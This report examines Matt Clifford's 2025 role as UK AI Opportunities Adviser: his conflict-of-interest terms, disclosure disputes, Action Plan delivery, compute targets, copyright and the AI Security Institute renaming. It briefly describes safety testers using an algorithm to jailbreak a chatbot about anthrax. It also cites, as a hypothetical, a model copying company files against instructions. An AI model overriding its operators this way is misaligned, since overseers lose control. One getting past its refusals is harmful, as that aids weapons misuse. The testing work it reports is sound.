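# Matt Clifford as Keir Starmer's AI Opportunities Adviser, January to July 2025

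## The appointment, its terms and Clifford's private investments

Matt Clifford, a British technology investor, was Prime Minister Keir Starmer's AI Opportunities Adviser from 13 January 2025 until the end of July that year. In 2011 he and Alice Bentinck founded Entrepreneurs First (EF), an investment company that backs people who want to start a technology business and helps them find co-founders. He stepped down as chief executive in 2023 but stayed on as chair, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*. In 2022 he became the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), an £800 million public funder of high-risk research. He resigned from ARIA in September 2026 after taking a job at the AI company Anthropic, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). From August to November 2023 he was Prime Minister Rishi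 Sunak's representative to the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting at Bletchley Park. From 22 July to 3 September 2024 he was lead reviewer for the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

The Action Plan is a set of 50 recommendations for building and using AI in Britain. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, commissioned it for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AI policy until Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the department in July 2026. The government published the plan and its response on 13 January 2025. It agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations, though DSIT's formal response, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), lists some as only "partially" agreed.

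### The post and its powers

Starmer appointed Clifford on the day the plan came out. In the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser* (2025), the official notice, the job had four parts:

- advising on policies to grow the AI sector and spread the use of AI through the economy;
- advising on ways to attract leading researchers and entrepreneurs to Britain;
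- acting as an ambassador on AI inside and outside government, including with the leading AI companies;
- advising on how Britain could strengthen its "sovereign" AI capability, meaning capability under national control.

Clifford reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary and received no pay. DSIT's public register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), gives his term as 13 January 2025 to 12 January 2026, though he served a little over half of it.

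The post was a direct ministerial appointment, a role that a minister fills by personal choice, usually without open competition. The UK government's *Updated desk note* (2024), which the Cabinet Office wrote for departments, set out the rules in force at the time. Ministers could use such appointments for short-term work, usually lasting less than 18 months, to get specialist advice, have someone champion a subject in public, or complete an independent task such as a review. Clifford's work on the Action Plan was a review, while the adviser's post combined advice with public representation.

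The Commissioner for Public Appointments does not oversee these roles. The Institute for Government's *How can ministers bring external support into departments?* says that people sometimes call the holders "tsars". It also says that in July 2023 the government promised annual lists of all direct appointees, but that departments had produced none by the time the paper was written.

An MP asked in January 2025 whether Clifford was a direct ministerial appointee or an unpaid special adviser. He was a public office holder with no contract of employment, bound by the Seven Principles of Public Life (the general standards for anyone in public office) and by the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. He was not a minister, a civil servant or a special adviser. Ministers lead departments and answer to Parliament for them. Civil servants are employees, appointed on merit, who must be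 impartial. Special advisers are political appointees, but they are also civil servants, with temporary contracts and their own code.

Clifford could not spend public money or give orders. Under the desk note, ministers may not delegate executive authority to a direct appointee. A senior civil servant must act as the appointee's sponsor, hold the budget and manage any staff. Special advisers face similar limits. The Institute for Government explains that they cannot use statutory powers or manage public funds.

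The official notice left the limits of Clifford's role slightly unclear by describing him as "bringing together a team" across Downing Street and DSIT. But the AI Opportunities Unit, the DSIT officials responsible for carrying out the plan, reported to the Technology Secretary. Every contract, grant and instruction during Clifford's tenure therefore came from a minister or an official. Clifford had access to the people who made those decisions and a mandate to advise them.

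### How the terms dealt with conflicts of interest

Clifford's terms were long because access of that kind is valuable to an investor. A conflict of interest exists where a private interest could sway a public decision, or could reasonably seem to. The appointee can declare the interest, the department can manage it by keeping the appointee away from certain decisions in either role, or the appointee can remove it by selling the asset or leaving the outside job. DSIT used all three methods with Clifford.

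Under the desk note, an appointment should not proceed unless the sponsor was satisfied that the person's outside interests created no actual conflict and that the department had dealt with any reasonably perceived one. In high-profile cases, this decision fell to the permanent secretary, the department's most senior official.

Clifford had to declare his financial and other interests to DSIT's permanent secretary, review the declaration every year and update it at once if anything changed. He also needed the permanent secretary's agreement before taking on new outside work. He had to withdraw from discussing or deciding any matter in which he had a financial interest.

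Further conditions covered companies that did all or a significant part of their business in five areas, which the terms call "the Scope":

- developing and deploying AI applications;
- training AI models;
- developing and deploying AI safety tools;
- developing digital skills in the UK;
- developing and deploying computing or digital infrastructure.

During the appointment, Clifford could not make new investments in such companies. He had to stay out of decisions to invest or divest, and he could not change the size of a holding without the permanent secretary's written agreement. If he was allowed to sell, the permanent secretary could also decide whether he should keep any gain made since the day before he started. He had to recuse himself from all public sector procurement decisions, which were the most obvious way an adviser could send money to a company he part-owned.

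Clifford had to sell one holding, his shares in Faculty, a British AI company known outside the industry mainly because Dominic Cummings hired it for the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 Brexit referendum. He agreed to use "reasonable endeavours" to sell them as soon as he could. If he had not sold them within six months, he and DSIT would decide what to do next. The price could be no higher than the shares were worth when he signed the agreement, so if the government's AI plans had since raised Faculty's value, the buyer would have received the gain. DSIT recorded the sale as complete on 24 February 2025, six weeks after he took the post, in the change log of its *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024).

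The department chose to separate Clifford from EF's investment work rather than require a sale. From his first day until ten weeks after his last, he had to stay out of all investment decisions and give EF no investment advice. He also could not advise EF's portfolio companies within the five areas, and EF could not invest in any company in those areas that he had advised or coached since his appointment. He left at the end of July 2025, so these limits ran to early October. The permanent secretary could lift them sooner by confirming in writing that Clifford held no commercially valuable confidential information about government policy for the relevant part of the industry.

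These restrictions governed what Clifford could decide and whom he could advise, and they look adequate for individual deals. They did much less to limit what he stood to gain. He kept his stake in EF, which remained free to buy into AI companies without him, and the published conditions did not cap the profit from shares he held until he left. The 2023 arrangement was stricter in one respect, because he had taken a sabbatical from EF while he worked on the summit, according to Byline Times in *Outside the system* (2023).

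### The 449 companies behind one entry

DSIT's February 2025 update of the public register lists 40 direct investments (including the Faculty shares Clifford had just sold), four more through a partnership, and six private funds. Several are clearly AI or computing businesses, including Honu AI, the San Francisco Compute Company and the German defence company Helsing. DSIT did not mark which holdings fell within the five areas. EF has a single entry, "Entrepreneur First Operations Limited (venture capital)". The register also lists Clifford as EF's chief executive, although according to ITPro he had left that job in 2023.

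In March 2025 the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale obtained the fuller list through a freedom of information request. The newsletter's *Revealed* reported that EF held stakes in 449 technology companies, many of them in health technology and life sciences. At least eight of the companies were involved in the Startup Coalition, an industry group that had lobbied for the government's proposal to let AI developers train on copyrighted work. EF's chief operating officer, Tom Shinner, sat on the coalition's board, and Google helped fund it. Ministers had met the group about once a month, on average, to discuss AI regulation and copyright.

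The conditions fit this situation badly. If the government were choosing a supplier and one bidder belonged to EF's portfolio, Clifford could withdraw, which would resolve the conflict. But the first task in his job description was to advise ministers on how to grow the British AI sector, and good advice would tend to raise the value of EF, in which he had a financial interest. Read literally, the duty to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest would have barred him from much of his work. DSIT must have intended a narrower reading, presumably one that separated decisions about particular companies from policy for a whole industry, but the published conditions do not state it.

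The narrower reading is defensible. A policy that helps all AI companies also helps EF's rivals. A government that wants advice from people who have built technology companies will mostly get people who own shares in them. Even an industry source who criticised the arrangement to Democracy for Sale accepted that entrepreneurs should be involved.

The defence is weakest on copyright. A rule that lets AI developers use books, films and music without a licence moves value from those industries to the AI industry, and Clifford's investments were heavily weighted towards AI. His Action Plan recommended reforming the rules on text and data mining (the automated copying of works for analysis, including AI training) so that they were at least as competitive as the EU's. But he made that recommendation as lead reviewer, under earlier terms, and the government had opened its copyright consultation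 before it published the plan. The conditions of January 2025 came too late to affect either. They bound Clifford and, on certain investments, EF, but did not stop EF's other executives from lobbying ministers. Democracy for Sale did not report that Clifford himself had lobbied for the coalition.

A spokesperson for the Startup Coalition replied that the group exists to advocate for British startups, so nobody should be shocked by its regular contact with ministers. Neither DSIT nor Clifford had responded when the March article appeared.

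### The argument over disclosure

In January 2025, a week after the appointment, Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported that Clifford had sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital while writing the Action Plan. The role never appeared in his public register. Hakluyt Capital is a £40 million investment fund set up by Varun Chandra, Starmer's business adviser, and has several AI companies in its portfolio. openDemocracy's *Revealed* had already reported in 2024 that Clifford was on the board and that he and Chandra had co-chaired a Downing Street meeting with the heads of major AI companies that August. DSIT at first told Democracy for Sale that Clifford had left the fund. Hakluyt Capital then said that he had stepped down only that week, after the newsletter began asking questions.

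Clifford said that the role was unpaid, that he had attended no meetings of the board and that he had given no advice on any AI company. He called it "crucial" to manage actual and perceived conflicts carefully and said he believed DSIT's measures did so. DSIT said he had fully declared all his relevant interests to the department. The newsletter understood that Clifford had told DSIT about both Hakluyt and the EF portfolio, and that DSIT had left them out of the public register. It understood that DSIT had omitted EF's investments because they were commercially sensitive.

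The same article raised Clifford's interest in Accurx, a health technology company that had earned at least £27 million from the NHS in four years. EF held about 12 per cent of the company on behalf of Clifford and other investors. The February register lists his unpaid seat on Accurx's board but not this shareholding. Clifford said he had never worked on any health policy related to the company's business.

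Feryal Clark, a junior minister at DSIT, replied for the government in Parliament on 21 January 2025. She said that Clifford had been directly appointed without pay, had declared his outside interests and had agreed a series of mitigations with the permanent secretary. "These are published on gov.uk," she added (*Matt Clifford*, Parallel Parliament, 2025). She did not answer the part of the question about political activity.

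Her last point overstated what was public, because EF's portfolio was not on the website. It is also unclear whether the adviser's own conditions were there yet, because the register carries an internal date of 12 February 2025. If that was when DSIT added the new post, the conditions were published three weeks after Clark said they had been. The register first went online on 10 October 2024, five weeks after Clifford's review ended and on the same day that DSIT answered a freedom of information request about Faculty's shareholders. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to that request states that officials held no total of the conflicts they had identified.

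Critics focused on the interests that the department knew about but did not publish. George Havenhand of Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, said the decision to withhold hundreds of interests raised serious questions about whether DSIT was managing the conflicts robustly. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, called it a "failure of government". If a general conflict cannot be removed without losing the adviser, the remaining safeguard is publication, which lets outsiders see the interest and discount the advice accordingly. They cannot do that if only the permanent secretary has read the list.

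Government policy supported both confidentiality and disclosure. The UK government's *Direct appointments* (2022) lets appointees declare their interests in confidence, but it also binds them to the code of conduct for board members, which requires them to declare publicly any private interest that may conflict, or may seem to conflict, with their public duties. A department could exempt an appointee from parts of the code if it made this clear in their terms, but the conditions DSIT published for Clifford contain no exemption. Commercial sensitivity does little to explain why the list was not published earlier, since DSIT released it on request two months later. The critics have the stronger case on disclosure, and their complaint is against the department more than against Clifford.

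None of the reporting shows that Clifford broke his terms, whether through a decision he should have stayed out of, a forbidden investment or a misuse of confidential information. This offers only limited reassurance, because DSIT published no record of when he recused himself and an outsider would have had little chance of spotting a breach.

Newspapers that were not running a campaign were more concerned about Clifford's influence than about whether he had broken rules. According to ITPro's summary of a 2024 Financial Times report, critics objected that an unelected investor had so much say over AI policy, and one found it "puzzling" that he could go from running the summit to "basically crafting" the government's strategy. Others told the Financial Times that he was personable and knew how to work with politicians. The film director and peer Beeban Kidron, who opposed the copyright proposal,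 told the Guardian that ministers who listen only to those who stand to benefit from a policy will naturally hear that it is a good idea. In the Observer, *Matt Clifford* (Clarke, 2025) traced his influence to 2022, when the investor Reid Hoffman showed him an early version of ChatGPT and Clifford went on to broker a meeting between Sunak and Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Hoffman was then on OpenAI's board and was also a backer of EF.

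Clifford finished his work as reviewer on 3 September 2024, which gave officials and ministers four months to consider his plan before it was published and accepted on the same day. An industry source complained to Democracy for Sale that the government had accepted every recommendation on the day of publication, a common charge that leaves out those four months.

The Cabinet Office has since tightened the process. Under the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), a role in a high-profile policy area, or unusually close to ministerial decisions, normally counts as higher-risk. Clifford's post would almost certainly have qualified. For such roles, a senior official must interview the candidate about conflicts of interest before the appointment, and the permanent secretary must give the Secretary of State an assessment of the risks. Departments must also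 list direct appointments on a central government web page, and their announcements should generally give the expected time commitment, the length of the appointment and any pay. Departments must still keep declarations of interests on file, but the paragraph on this no longer includes the 2024 note's remark that publishing such material may sometimes be appropriate.

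## What was delivered under the AI Opportunities Action Plan

Thirty of the Action Plan's 50 recommendations concern the foundations of AI, 19 concern its use in public services and business, and the last one concerns home-grown AI companies. By foundations Clifford meant computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. In the plan, which DSIT published as an independent report, he advised the government to:

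- expand the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and companies, at least twentyfold by 2030;
- create AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get planning permission and electricity more quickly;
- offer AI developers at least five valuable public datasets through a planned National Data Library;
- set up a headhunting team to bring leading researchers to Britain;
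- keep funding the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models, and reform the copyright rules that affect AI training.

Clifford expected the state to own or allocate only a small share of the computing power Britain would need. Private data centres would have to supply much of the rest, and he proposed the Growth Zones to attract them.

Clifford's advice on public services followed a sequence he called "Scan > Pilot > Scale". Officials would look for AI tools that might help, try them cheaply, and spread the successful ones across the country. He thought government already had good pilots but left them small and isolated. He wanted a purchasing process that added checks only as contracts grew, and he wanted AI specialists to be paid at least 75 per cent of the private-sector rate. He also suggested a "champion" in each major industry to draw up plans for using AI.

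The final recommendation was to create a unit that could invest in AI companies, form joint ventures with them and give them access to computing power and public data. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the most advanced AI is governed. Clifford compared this approach to the way Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board directly steered industrial growth in the 1960s.

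DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025) marks 47 recommendations as agreed and two as partially agreed. It does not state whether the government agreed with the recommendation on copyright, only that the government had launched a consultation.

### Who carried it out

Clifford stayed on to support the plan's implementation, according to Computer Weekly's *The AI Opportunities Action Plan is recommended reading*. The AI Opportunities Unit tracked progress across government. DSIT took on most of the recommendations. It shared the work on skills with the Department for Education and the work on media data with the culture department, while sponsoring departments dealt with their own regulators. Much of the plan also depended on money that only the Treasury could provide, through that year's spending review.

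Clifford could explain the plan to companies and press ministers to keep to it. The official documents on delivery record the decisions of ministers and departments, but not his advice. DSIT's progress report of January 2026 does not mention him.

### January to July 2025

On 13 January DSIT named Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as the first AI Growth Zone. The zone depended on finding a private partner to build a data centre there, with an initial capacity of 100 megawatts and up to 500 later. DSIT planned to start looking for the partner in the spring and to begin choosing other zones around the same time.

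Kyle also promised a team to support British AI companies. In his written statement, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (UK Parliament, 2025), he compared the team to the Vaccines Task Force, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. The team became the Sovereign AI Unit.

According to The Stack (2025), the June spending review allocated £2 billion to the Action Plan to fund AISI, an education programme and a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, with up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit. Some senior figures in the data centre industry welcomed the focus on "sovereign AI" but complained that the government had not clearly defined the term. About a week after the review, Clifford announced that he would leave at the end of July.

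In July DSIT published its long-term plan for computing power, the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). The department had promised it for the spring, but July roughly met Clifford's proposed six-month limit. DSIT forecast that Britain would need at least six gigawatts of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, three times the country's existing data centre capacity. It wanted several Growth Zones of at least 500 megawatts each and one of more than a gigawatt. It aimed to confirm the first zones and start developing them by the end of 2025, so the programme was still at the planning stage six months after the Culham announcement.

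The Sovereign AI Unit had started work by then. Its first projects included £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium building a dataset for drug discovery, and partnerships with the AI companies Anthropic and Cohere. The unit was also seeking to expand a fellowship for AI researchers run by the investment firm Pillar VC and ARIA, which Clifford chaired.

Kyle opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol the same month. The University of Bristol said Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, would together raise Britain's capacity to 23 AI exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.

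The roadmap's figure of "up to £2 billion" is easily confused with the one in the spending review, but it covers only public computing: over £1 billion for the AI Research Resource and up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The AI Research Resource money appears to be in both totals, so adding them would count it twice. Starmer mixed up the two figures in January 2026, when he wrote that the government had committed £2 billion to the twentyfold expansion, which gets a little over half that in the roadmap.

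### What the count of 38 out of 50 measures

In January 2026 DSIT announced that the government had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions. Downing Street's own data science team built the dashboard behind the count, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, so the government was assessing its own progress. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) pointed out that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

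The figure is also easy to misread, because most recommendations ask the government to act and few specify an outcome. The government meets a commitment when it does what it promised, such as publishing a strategy or creating a unit. It allocates money when it gives a programme a budget, which it may spend over several years or not spend in full. It achieves a result when something changes outside government, such as when a data centre starts running or patients get a diagnosis sooner.

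The government met its commitment to create the Sovereign AI Unit and allocated it up to £500 million. Clifford wanted the result to be a British company at the frontier of AI, which would take years. DSIT planned to launch the unit's main investment phase in April 2026, with the venture capitalist James Wise as chair. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reported that by November the unit was investing in start-ups and giving them computing time.

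The Growth Zones had a bigger headline figure but less delivery to support it. By January 2026 the government had designated five: Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, the North East of England and Lanarkshire in Scotland. DSIT credited them with "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and creating more than 15,000 jobs. Yet in the same report, DSIT lists moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do. Its accompanying fact sheet more accurately describes a wider total of £68 billion since January 2025 as "pledged".

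Part of the £28.2 billion may not even have been pledged. When the government announced the North East zone in September 2025, it said the zone could attract up to £20 billion. Spotlight on Corruption later asked DSIT for the source of that figure, and DSIT replied that it was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, according to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), a newsletter whose author advised the group on its research. Ten large data centres in the area had already received planning permission in March 2025, and developers planned no others. If the £28.2 billion includes the full £20 billion, about 70 per cent of the government's total was an estimate of what a site could absorb, not money anyone had committed.

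Clifford had advised ministers to win local support for the zones, but Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) found that ministers and the most senior officials held only one meeting with local authorities before designating their areas. Between July 2024 and June 2026, 84 per cent of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Spotlight on Corruption is not neutral, since it wants a halt to new data centres until stricter rules are in place. But the lack of early contact with councils is a practical problem as well as a democratic one, because these projects need local consent and a grid connection.

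By late 2026 both were causing trouble. According to Koopman's *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (2026), data centre projects were stalling in planning in October, which put an immediate strain on the government's Budget promise of faster electricity connections. In November a House of Lords committee opened an inquiry into whether Britain could build enough computing infrastructure for its AI ambitions (Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity*, 2026). In August, however, the government had announced a £300 million investment in Scotland's Lanarkshire zone (Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026).

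### AI in public services

The strongest result in the January 2026 report was in the NHS, where AI now helps to read a third of chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. But the AI Diagnostic Fund, which paid for this, began before the Action Plan. Clifford had cited it in the plan as a good example, noting that the NHS had already divided £21 million among networks covering 66 hospital trusts. The plan may have encouraged the government to continue the programme.

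Other projects were at earlier stages. About 1,000 officials in 22 local authorities were using Minute, a tool that writes up meetings. DSIT expected to offer Extract, which turns old planning documents into usable data, to all councils by spring 2026. Companies had delivered a million free AI courses with government backing, though that figure doesn't measure what people learned.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticised the wider effort to modernise public services. Published in June 2026, it covers digital government in general rather than Clifford's recommendations specifically, but those recommendations depend on the same systems and staff. The committee found no clear plan for achieving the government's vision. It singled out the claim that digitisation could save £45 billion a year as the kind of optimism that damages the government's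 credibility. In October the government told the committee that it could not publish annual figures for its spending on digital transformation because its financial systems did not allow it (UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026)). Without those figures it is hard to judge whether the savings from any AI tool justify the cost.

At a public discussion in Bradford after he left the post, Clifford said the government had achieved a good deal, though more slowly than he would have wished. Highfield reported in *How Britain can harness the AI revolution* that Clifford had found practical obstacles in government, including getting data into the right place and format, training staff, ensuring compliance, and an "understandable paranoia" about what might go wrong. Clifford also thought British companies were "pretty bad at adopting technology".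 Because he was assessing a plan he had written, his praise is weaker evidence than his account of the obstacles, which fits what the committee found.

### The twentyfold target, from recommendation to machines

The computing target, a twentyfold expansion in capacity, is the easiest part of the plan to track because it is numerical. Clifford's case for it rested on two assumptions, which he put in footnotes. The first was that the computing power AI requires would keep quadrupling every year. At that rate, a twentyfold expansion covers a little over two years of growth, which is why he described the task as having to "run to stand still". The second was that by 2030 each pound spent on chips would buy eight times as much computing power. Buying 20 times the capacity at 2030 prices would therefore cost only about two and a half times as much.

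In July 2025, DSIT turned the recommendation into a measurable target of increasing computing capacity from 21 AI exaFLOPS to 420 by 2030. The budget was over £1 billion, with annual spending expected to pass £300 million in 2029. DSIT planned to buy both dedicated supercomputers and cloud computing.

The starting figure of 21 exaFLOPS is the capacity of Isambard-AI, which The Stack reported when the machine was still a £225 million project under Rishi Sunak. Because Isambard-AI is the baseline, it doesn't count towards the twentyfold rise, although in January 2026 DSIT listed its launch as evidence that the government was "already making good" on the target. DSIT deserves some credit for choosing a demanding baseline, since public capacity in 2024 was only 2 exaFLOPS, and 20 times that would have been 40.

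| Machine | Who funded it | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn, Cambridge | Sunak's government, 2023 | Running, with about 1,024 Intel chips |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | Sunak's government, 2023 | Opened in July 2025, with about 5,448 Nvidia chips |
| Expansion at Cambridge | Starmer's government, confirmed in January 2026 | DSIT planned a sixfold increase by spring 2026 |
| National supercomputer, Edinburgh (separate from the twentyfold target) | Starmer's government, 2025 | Procurement under way in autumn 2026 |

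The funding for the first two machines was in place more than a year before Clifford became Starmer's adviser. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* (2023) announced it on the first day of the Bletchley Park summit, where Clifford represented Sunak, but the funding followed a separate review of Britain's computing needs. The builders expected Isambard-AI to be working by summer 2024, but it opened a year late.

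The machines funded since then have been slow to arrive. On 27 April 2026 the junior minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that Isambard-AI and Dawn had about the same number of chips as in July 2025 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The target could still be met, since chips should get cheaper and DSIT scheduled more of the spending for later years. DSIT expected the Edinburgh machine to come online in 2027, but EPCC (2026), the university centre that will run it, now expects to begin the service in the first quarter of 2028. Clifford had left this kind of general scientific computing out of his review and only urged the government to settle the question.

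In an evaluation of the existing machines for the government, the consultancy London Economics called the speed of their set-up "remarkable", as Salmon reported. Researchers at 43 universities had used them for 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. But London Economics also saw signs that capacity was beginning to limit demand as the Sovereign AI Unit gave computing time to start-ups. Another consultancy, Technopolis, forecast that Britain's total demand for AI computing would rise roughly thirtyfold by 2031. If that is right, the state would supply a smaller share than it does now, even with a twentyfold increase in public capacity.

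Clifford can fairly take credit for the target of "at least 20x by 2030". He recommended it, ministers adopted it in the same terms, and the Treasury funded it five months later, which is more influence than most government advisers have. An earlier government had paid for Isambard-AI and Dawn, so the credit for those is not his. He should not be blamed for slow purchasing either, since his terms kept him out of procurement.

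Clifford's effect as adviser is harder to establish than his effect as the plan's author. He recommended expanding the AI Research Resource during the review he finished in September 2024. The funding and the roadmap came while he was adviser, and pressing for both would have been part of his job. But a Labour government might well have expanded the resource without him, perhaps by less, because the case for public AI computing was already familiar in Whitehall. Maria Luciana, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told The Stack that he had been the "public face of UK AI globally", which is good evidence that he was prominent but weak evidence that he influenced any particular decision.

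### The dispute over copyright

Clifford's recommendation on text and data mining met more resistance than anything else in the plan. He argued that uncertainty about copyright was holding back both AI and the creative industries, and that the EU had found a way to support AI while leaving rights holders in control of their work. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. The equivalent British exception covers only non-commercial research.

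In its consultation, which opened in December 2024, the government favoured a system close to the EU's. Writers, musicians and film-makers objected that this would require them to protect work they already owned, and that an opt-out would be little use if they could not find out which works AI companies had copied.

The argument moved to Parliament through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a wider measure on sharing data. Beeban Kidron led the House of Lords in amending it to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they had used. The government used its Commons majority to remove the amendment, and the Lords voted for new versions several times in May and June 2025 before giving way. The bill became law in June without requiring disclosure or creating a new copyright exception for AI training. It required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI and an economic impact assessment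 of their options.

Neither side had won by the time Clifford left. He had recommended a more permissive law, and his critics sometimes treated the policy as his. His AI investments gave them a reason to object to his support for it. He had finished his review three months before the consultation opened, so ministers may have drawn on his work when they prepared it, but the published documents do not show that the idea came from him.

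DSIT's January 2026 progress report lists no reform of the text and data mining rules. It does describe progress on a less contentious recommendation, to create a collection of British media that AI developers could license. The government had only partially agreed to this, but in June 2025 it announced a Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for licensing digitised cultural works. By January 2026 the exchange was running a pilot with 12 institutions, including the National Archives and the Natural History Museum, both of which Clifford had suggested as partners.

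## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute and Clifford's views on AI risk

Peter Kyle renamed AISI, which Clifford had helped to create, and narrowed its brief while the copyright consultation was still open. AISI tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before their release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes four experts there trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked in various ways and, when the chatbot refused, used a custom algorithm. A successful attack shows the developer where its safeguards are weak.

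On his website, Clifford writes that he led the design of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak's government set up in 2023 and later turned into AISI. Ian Hogarth, another technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June 2023, according to the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). Clifford joined the advisory board on 3 November 2023, the day after his job as Sunak's summit representative ended. DSIT also calls him AISI's vice-chair in its conditions for the adviser's post, but does not include that title in its list of his appointments. DSIT did not expect the role to conflict with advising on AI opportunities.

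None of the sources cited here gives the date he left these roles, but it was probably between June 2025 and April 2026. DSIT marked his board seat "ongoing" in February 2025. In June, when Clifford announced that he would leave Downing Street, Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* still listed him as a board member. But UKTN's *Matt Clifford to step back as Prime Minister's AI advisor* (2025) named only EF and ARIA as posts he would keep. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records that on 3 September he introduced himself to MPs as ARIA's chair and a former government adviser on AI, without mentioning AISI. By April 2026 he was describing his time at AISI in the past tense.

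### What Kyle announced

Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that AISI would now be called the AI Security Institute. He had published the Action Plan a month earlier, and an international AI summit had taken place in Paris a few days before. The new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on such crimes, including the use of AI to make images of child abuse.

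The same press release said AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", while Kyle promised its work "won't change". These statements are hard to reconcile, because bias had been part of AISI's remit. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Sunak said when he set AISI up that it would explore "all the risks", from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme. AISI had also invited grant applications on social harms, according to Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025).

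Ten days later Kyle (2025) set out his reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He wrote that the change brought AISI into line with what the public expected of it. Other parts of DSIT would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and through work on AI assurance, which checks that a system does what its maker claims. He had also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers let other people download them.

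Kyle ended with a warning that the press release had left out. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He said that the extent of these risks was still unknown and that the country must not ignore them. About 100 experts had worked on the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Britain had proposed it at the Bletchley Park summit, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Clifford had led the negotiations for that summit, so he had some part in the origins of the report Kyle cited.

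On the day of the renaming, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It was the work of the new Sovereign AI Unit, which Clifford had proposed in his final recommendation. The two sides would share ideas about using AI in public services and scientific research. Meyer reported that the government also planned to adapt its policies on jobs and innovation using Anthropic's data on how people use Claude at work. The agreement was not legally binding and left future purchasing decisions open, according to The Stack's *UK gov takes a sharp right on AI governance*.

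The press release quotes Kyle, Hogarth and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but not Clifford, who has no known public comment on the renaming. He was well placed to influence it, since he was AISI's vice-chair, advised Kyle directly and had a job that included dealing with the leading AI companies. But no published document shows that he suggested the new name, argued against it or negotiated with Anthropic. In April 2026, on the BBC podcast *Going for Growth*, he used the new name without remarking on it and said that AISI moved at least as fast as the best start-ups he had invested in.

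### What "security" covers

"Security" usually implies an attacker, while "safety" also includes harm that nobody intended. If a council uses AI to decide who gets help with housing, and the system turns down one ethnic group more often than others, that is a safety problem in the broad sense Sunak used, even without an attacker. Such problems have been outside AISI's focus since February 2025.

A criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers is both a safety and a security problem. AISI worked on cyberattack risks before and after it was renamed.

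The hardest case to classify as safety or security is a model that acts against the people running it, for example by copying a company's files after being told to leave them alone. Researchers treat this as a central problem of AI safety. It counts as a security problem only if the model is treated as the adversary, roughly as Kyle did in his letter. Kyle, the minister responsible, had written that AISI was still concerned with such cases, although its new name suggests otherwise.

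Several critics took the name at face value. Meyer wrote that Britain appeared to be "falling into lockstep" with President Donald Trump, and that AISI no longer seemed to focus on the danger of AI running out of control. The first point was plausible because Britain and the United States had both just refused to sign the declaration from the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to Meyer, many people had been sure that Trump's administration would not sign the declaration because it referred to inclusive AI.

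The government gave other reasons for refusing to sign, saying the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with harder questions about national security. In *AI Security Institute*, his written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said AISI's new name better matched the priorities its staff had "always focussed on", and Hogarth said much the same.

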